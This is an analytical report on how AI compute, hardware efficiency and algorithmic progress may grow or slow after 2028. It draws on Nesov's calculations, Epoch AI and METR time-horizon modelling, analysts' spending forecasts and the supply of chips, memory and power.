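All these rates of algorithmic progress rest on the assumption that a single number applies to models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for a further factor of less than 10.

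Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, the language models of the early 2010s, with transformers, the design that nearly all large models now use. The transformer's advantage is modest on small models but grows with compute. Suppose a new method is as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would be 256 times as efficient. By including such effects, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

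The paper relies on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a modern model. Its result still matters if compute growth slows, because part of what looked like algorithmic progress was a benefit of scaling up and would shrink. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found gains of under 100 times in eleven years, or at most 1.5 times a year. Slower growth would also leave laboratories less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

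### Candidate breakthroughs for 2028 to 2032

| Candidate | Stage | Gain claimed | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links in the package | Customers have tested systems; suppliers are adding capacity | 3.5 times less power for the network | Nvidia, a seller |
| Memory stacked on the processor | Simulations | Much faster access to memory | Researchers |
| Inference chips with cheaper memory | Intel presented a design in August 2026 | Up to 480 GB on a 350-watt card | Intel, a seller |
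| Training in 4 bits | Tested on a 12-billion-parameter model in 2025 | Up to twice the speed of 8 bits | Nvidia, a seller |
| New training methods such as Muon | In use for large models | Half the compute, or about 10% less in a later test | Moonshot AI, a model developer; academic researchers |

Chips now send data to each other mostly through copper wires, which work well only over short distances. Beyond a few metres, separate plug-in modules convert the signals to light. Co-packaged optics saves energy by converting them beside the chip, inside the same package. Nvidia's finance chief said in December 2026 that some customers had finished testing the technology and set up systems with it. The direct saving is limited, since if the network took a tenth of a site's power, Nvidia's claimed 3.5-fold reduction would free about 7% of the site's power. Optical links could bring a larger benefit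 by letting many more chips work together as if they were in one rack.

Stacking memory directly on the processor would shorten the path between them much further. AMD has stacked processors on top of cache memory since 2023, but stacking high-bandwidth memory on a GPU traps heat. In simulations that the Belgian research centre imec published in December 2025, the GPU got hotter than 140 °C. Design changes, including halving the GPU's clock speed, brought this down to about 71 °C. Such chips are unlikely to reach large volumes before 2030, because no company has yet shown one working at full power.

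*Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes Intel's inference chip of that name, which uses LPDDR5x, the type of memory found in phones, instead of HBM. Intel's own card will have 160 GB, and its partners can build versions with up to 480 GB. LPDDR5x is slower than HBM but takes about a third as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, so it could ease the memory shortage for work that depends more on the amount of memory than on its speed. Google also now makes a TPU only for inference.

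Training in 4 bits is closer to practical use. In 2025, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way and reported almost the same accuracy as with 8 bits. Frontier models are far larger, and a small loss of accuracy could matter more in a run costing billions of dollars. If the method works at that scale, it would provide a one-time gain that at most doubles the speed of arithmetic and speeds up the whole run by less.

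Claimed gains from new training methods often shrink under careful testing. In 2024, Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, adapted it for large models and reported in 2025 that it needed about half the compute of the standard method, AdamW. Later that year, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared such methods after tuning them all equally well. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with model size, so results on small models can either overstate or understate the gains on large ones.

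Forecasters shouldn't add these candidates on top of the historical trends, because the measured rates already include earlier breakthroughs such as tensor cores, HBM and the transformer. Optical links and better use of memory will probably help chipmakers keep up gains of 40% a year, especially once the gains from lower precision run out. A much faster rate would need a change as large as the transformer, and none of the candidates has shown an effect that large so far. Wafer-scale chips and early quantum processors, which Heffernan also discusses, don't change this assessment.

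### Effective compute if power grows 1.5 times a year

Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. Its growth is:

growth in effective compute = growth in power × growth in computing per watt × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that shortages slow the growth in AI's electricity supply from 1.8 to 1.5 times a year.

| Case | Computing per watt | Algorithms | Physical compute per year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute after three years |
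|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale gains only | 1.26× | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.8× | 23× |
| Low | 1.26× | 3× | 1.9× | 5.7× | 180× |
| Middle | 1.4× | 3× | 2.1× | 6.3× | 250× |
| High | 1.52× | 6× | 2.3× | 13.7× | 2,600× |

The hardware rate in the high case is the top of EPRI's range and includes a one-time halving of precision, so it can't continue indefinitely. The first row uses the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. That rate is pessimistic for the frontier, because physical compute would still be growing and some of the gains from scale would continue.

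Slower growth in power matters less than these differences might suggest. If power grew 1.8 times a year, the middle case would reach about 430 times after three years instead of 250. Algorithms could make up the difference by improving 3.6 times a year instead of 3, which is well within the uncertainty of current estimates. To do the same, hardware would have to improve by 68% a year instead of 40%, faster than any of the measured trends.

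### Why savings have gone into larger models

A laboratory could use these gains to cut its costs. At the middle rates, three years of progress would cut the compute needed to train a model as good as Grok 4 by a factor of 27. Training would take about 5,000 H100-equivalents for three and a half months, instead of about 136,000. Newer chips would reduce the electricity needed by a further factor of 2.7.

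Frontier laboratories' training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year even as each dollar bought more computing. More compute still produces better models, and customers pay more for the best ones. Efficiency gives a laboratory only a short lead because competitors soon learn the same methods, so it also needs more chips to stay ahead. Efficiency also makes buying another chip more attractive, because each chip can do more useful work.

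Inference is similar, because cheaper tokens make new uses affordable, such as agents that work for hours on one task. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones that will soon match today's frontier models. Efficiency gains would therefore reduce demand for power and chips only if larger models stopped being worth their cost or cheaper inference stopped leading to new uses.

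## Models of compute growth after 2029

If AI companies could no longer raise their spending each year, computing power would keep growing, but only as fast as hardware improved. Several researchers have tried to estimate when spending will stop rising and how much growth would then slow. Some base their estimates on the money available, others on construction times or the companies' share of the world's chips.

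### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, published his estimate in May 2025. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compared the largest training systems at two-year intervals and extended the trend:

| Year | Training system | FLOP/s, 16-bit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
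| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems grows about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 each year. From 2024, their cost grows by a factor of 2.35 each year. Nesov called a cost of $140 billion borderline plausible, but he thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then.

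Once the cost of a system stops rising, its speed can grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. Speed would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that at the lower rate takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Nesov gives 22 years, which means that the next 2,000-fold increase would last until about 2050.

He also expected later increases in compute to have less effect, because developers are running out of text. The 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If that model used only a thirty-second of its parameters for each token, as some efficient designs do, it would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might instead have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, and repetition helps much less after about the fifth pass.

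The first part of the calculation has held up well. Nesov expected Abilene to have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and Epoch AI's November estimate was 1.0 million. A comment below the article predicted campuses of 2 GW in 2028 and 5 GW only in 2029 to 2031. The largest campus Epoch AI expects to be complete in 2028 will have 2.3 GW.

His doubts about funding in 2028 now look too strong. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that SpaceX's plans for 2027 alone would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. But $770 billion for one system in 2030 is still hard to imagine, since OpenAI's entire compute budget through that year is $856 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that the largest training clusters of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. To reach that, costs would have to grow from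 Abilene's by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

### Objections about margins, wafers and research budgets

Much of a system's cost is Nvidia's profit, so the same budget could buy more compute if competition lowered that profit. One commenter expected shrinking margins to cut data centre costs by 30 to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22 years, because margins can fall only once. Another comment put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost. Removing all of it would save about ten months. If margins fell before 2029, growth would be faster this decade and the slowdown afterwards would look sharper.

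Another objection is based on factory output. A training system's computing power depends on the computing power of each square millimetre of silicon, the amount of silicon produced, and the share of it that goes into that system. The commenter expected these to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year for three years, or about 3.3 a year combined. Some of that growth was temporary because it came from AI taking capacity from other products, which was still possible while AI used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. After that, the commenter expected efficiency to grow 1.2 times a year and silicon output 1.3 times, with no further gain in share, for a total of about 1.55 times a year.

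Nesov reached almost the same rate by projecting spending. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies were each spending about $80 billion a year. If AI spending grows by a similar factor after its own boom, the budget for a training system grows by a factor of about 1.1 a year. With price-performance growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.55 a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s first, followed by a recovery from a lower level.

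The argument about wafers has become stronger since 2025, because AI chips will probably take up most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by the end of 2027.

Growth could also fall below 1.4 times a year. One commenter pointed out that chip designers pay for research out of sales, so efficiency gains might almost stop if sales stopped growing. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend had continued through many changes in the source of the gains. Semiconductor research also takes years to reach products, so some benefits of this decade's spending should arrive in the next.

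*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) independently projects a middle scenario in which the world's computing capacity levels off at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s by 2045. That equals roughly 400 billion H100s, or 10,000 times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by September 2026, and implies average growth of about 1.6 times a year. In the paper's slow scenario, computing per dollar doubles only once in five years and once more in the following ten.

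### Longer waits between investments

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if investors remained willing to pay. Few would risk a thousandfold increase in one step, so companies expand in stages and check the revenue from each stage before funding the next. Larger stages take longer to build:

| What limits the expansion | Size of the laboratory's investment | Lead time |
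|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035 instead.

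The delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. If each stage multiplies compute by 2.2, each takes about four months longer than the one before. Over five stages, the extra waits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, which add up to five years. Epoch AI said the effect could be half as large, which would make the delay about two and a half years.

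The argument concerns a laboratory's total compute. Epoch AI noted that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of that total.

So far this model has fitted chip factories better than data centres. Epoch AI's article cited a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion campus, but its later schedule shows the currently planned buildings finished in 2028. Colossus 2 took only about 16 months to reach a gigawatt. Companies have also ordered far ahead of their revenue. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. But new chip and memory plants have not become faster to build, and they largely determine what companies can buy in 2028.

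### How long laboratories can outgrow the industry

The largest laboratories have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a bigger share of its output. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that they could use up the remaining room within a few years. In his example, the top two laboratories have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world total triples:

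share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

The table adds a second case, in which the world total grows only 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI measured later in 2026.

| Years from the start | Share if the world total triples | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100%, impossible |
| 5 | 84% | |

At the measured rate, the two laboratories would reach 100% almost two years sooner than in You's example. In practice, other users' needs would stop them well before that.

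From then on, laboratories could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's total compute also quadrupled. With price-performance improving 1.4 times a year, spending would have to almost triple each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2029, or 7 or 8% of the world's economic output. You considers this feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

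Nesov doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, and a simple calculation also shows a gradual slowdown. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year and spending then stays flat. Better price-performance still makes each year's purchases 1.4 times as powerful as the previous year's. Ignoring retired chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the fourth. Nesov's drop to 1.4 is more abrupt because it applies to the newest training system, while this calculation covers all the chips in use. A laboratory could soften the drop by linking several generations of data centres for one training run.

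### Spending forecasts in late 2026

Many financial analysts now expect spending to level off in 2028, before the date in Nesov's calculation:

| Forecaster | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI capex | Almost doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth close to zero early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | |
| Baird | Hyperscalers | Up 40% or slightly less | |
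| Entext | Hyperscalers | Up about 25% | |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | Down about 10% |
| SemiAnalysis | Accelerators only | $627 billion | Up 21%, to $758 billion |

Baird's forecast comes from Business Today's *Nvidia saga*, and the other bank and research forecasts come from 文 (2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. JPMorgan also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on 151 GW of new data centres from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, which amounts to five years of flat spending at the 2027 level. The average of 30 GW a year is barely above the 28 GW that the industry added in 2026 and far below the 45 to 50 GW that chip factories could support in 2027. The gap with chip supply suggests that JPMorgan may count fewer sites.

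SemiAnalysis, which had published some of the highest forecasts, lowered them on 13 November. It now expects spending on accelerators to reach $796 billion in 2029, 41% below its previous forecast (456X Semi-AI, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026), and $923 billion in 2030. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at AI laboratories and tighter financing, and less to delays at 5.8 GW of American data centres.

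Most of the reduction comes from lower prices for memory and Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of the silicon area that chipmakers will ship from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%. The forecast therefore supports the commenters who expected Nvidia's margins to shrink. In the forecast, spending grows about 14% a year from 2027 to 2030. With the usual gains in price-performance, buyers would add about 1.6 times as much computing power each year as they did the year before. That is close to the growth rate in the discussion of Nesov's article, but it starts a year or two earlier.

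Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, disputes the size of the cut. He considers the infrastructure plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled, with room to renegotiate only from 2029. Ten days before the cut, SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 GW of capacity behind SpaceX's plans.

Which model of compute growth proves right will probably depend on revenue. Gartner, a research firm, expects AI companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover that spending and earn a 12% return, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner does not expect owners to earn that return before the end of 2032.

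Gartner's chief forecaster also told CNBC that the industry already had more computing capacity than demand. Companies that rent out chips report the opposite, with customers lined up for years (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Rising rental prices and long delivery times in 2026 support the rental companies' account, although demand at current prices doesn't prove that the investment will pay for itself.

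Analysts' forecasts have also been much too low before, most recently for 2026. Even so, many now expect a slowdown. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* reports that Wells Fargo told clients most investors agreed capex would "likely slow meaningfully in 2028".

Politics could worsen the slowdown. Candidates who campaigned for a temporary pause on data centres won in Texas and Georgia in November 2026. But no incoming governor of a major data-centre state has promised a permanent ban, according to the bank Nomura.

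### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. AI labs' revenue was tripling each year when the report came out, and at that rate would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before the end of the decade.

Anthropic has done much better than that. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. It spent $0.58 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. Quarterly growth slowed from 140% to 45%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, but at 45% a quarter revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

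Anthropic's revenue growth weakens one of the assumptions behind Nesov's funding limit. A comment in the discussion suggested that if AI did not get much better than it was in 2025, the winning companies might settle at revenues of around $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies had. It suggested that if AI did get much better, they might instead take a share of the world's spending on labour, which is tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even at half its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would pass $100 billion a year in early 2027.

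Revenue would still have to reach that scale quickly. Staying on the trend line would cost about $5.5 trillion in 2029 and, if spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, $18 trillion in 2031, about a sixth of today's world economy. Customers could not cover such costs for long just by shifting money from other software or from wages, so AI would have to raise total output substantially within a few years.

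*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that new chip factories cost little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could subsidise an entire new generation of them. But chipmakers would need the orders years in advance.

### Supply due around or after 2029

| Source of supply | When it could matter | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| New memory plants | First output in the second half of 2028, more from 2029 | Construction under way |
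| ASML's new campus | First phase in 2029 | Company plan |
| Chip factories started in 2027 | 2029 to 2032 | Depends on orders for the early 2030s |
| Newly ordered gas turbines | After 2030 | Manufacturers are selling delivery slots |
| Reactors started in 2027 | Probably after 2033 | Depends on permits and long-term buyers |
| Data centres in orbit | After 2028, at first in small amounts | Speculative |

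The range for chip factories combines Patel's estimate of two to three years for construction with Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years, which includes permits and the slow start of production. Much of the capacity that companies decide in 2027 to build will therefore arrive after 2029. If spending flattens in 2028, chipmakers may cancel some of these plants. If they build them anyway, a surplus of chips could lower prices in the early 2030s, which would help laboratories with limited budgets.

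Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI, and nuclear reactors usually take longer than gas plants. Reopening a closed reactor, as at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, can be quicker, but few are in good enough condition.

Orbital data centres would avoid the grid and local opposition. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026), a summary of an interview, says one gigawatt would need 150 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket. Putting into orbit the 45 to 50 GW that the industry might add on the ground in 2027 would take about 7,000 launches, or nearly 20 a day for a year. Repairs would also be difficult. Satellites need the same chips as data centres on Earth, so they would not ease a shortage of wafers or memory.

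### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly.

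In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves faster when laboratories have more compute E for experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. After a period of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

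Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use the same methods. Time horizons rose roughly linearly with compute on logarithmic scales, with similar slopes for both families. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are too few to settle the question.

The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model projects that AI systems will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend, so these dates are probably too late. A compute slowdown could still delay progress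 in the same proportion.

OpenAI's newer plans contain a similar slowdown. They would take its capacity from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW by the end of 2030. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, compute would grow 3.5 times a year through 2027 and 1.9 times a year after that. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would grow about half as fast after 2027 as before.

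The model's main weakness is its assumption that experiment compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. If AI can do much of the research, slower chip growth matters less.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models both effects. In its model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but more capable models also make research more productive. Research capacity doubles each year if compute quadruples, but grows by only about 18% a year if compute grows 1.4-fold. The paper also assumes, without having measured it, that research on the same compute is ten times as fast with a model that beats top experts in every field as with one that can automate coding. A gain that large could outweigh several years of slow hardware growth.

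The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason: scaling brings weak returns. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a millionfold increase takes under nine years, but at 1.4 times a year it takes 41. However, a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

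Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Reinforcement learning had driven much of the recent progress, and he thought laboratories could increase the compute they used for it about tenfold before it matched the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Like the laboratories' rising share of the world's chips, this source of growth eventually runs out. He added that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

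A reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that progress would stay fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. If algorithms improved threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before even if experiment compute grew much more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic progress would slow, since compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew a little over threefold a year in their data. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, to about 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years.

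A slowdown in compute would also take time to affect AI progress. In the discussion of Nesov's article, one commenter guessed that if laboratories froze both their compute and their hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate, because researchers would learn to use their existing chips better. Training methods also need time to catch up with new hardware. The commenter therefore expected that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not be obvious in AI progress until around 2031 or 2032. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a faster response, with half of the adjustment happening within months. On the slower estimate, models could keep improving quickly for two years after spending stopped growing, so new models would be a late sign of a slowdown.

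A slowdown at the frontier would also help smaller developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that disappointing revenue could lead companies to cut investment sharply, leaving progress more dependent on algorithms, which competitors can copy more easily than they can buy a multi-gigawatt campus. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if revenue doesn't grow enough to pay for continued scaling, the gap in compute between the largest developers and the rest may shrink.
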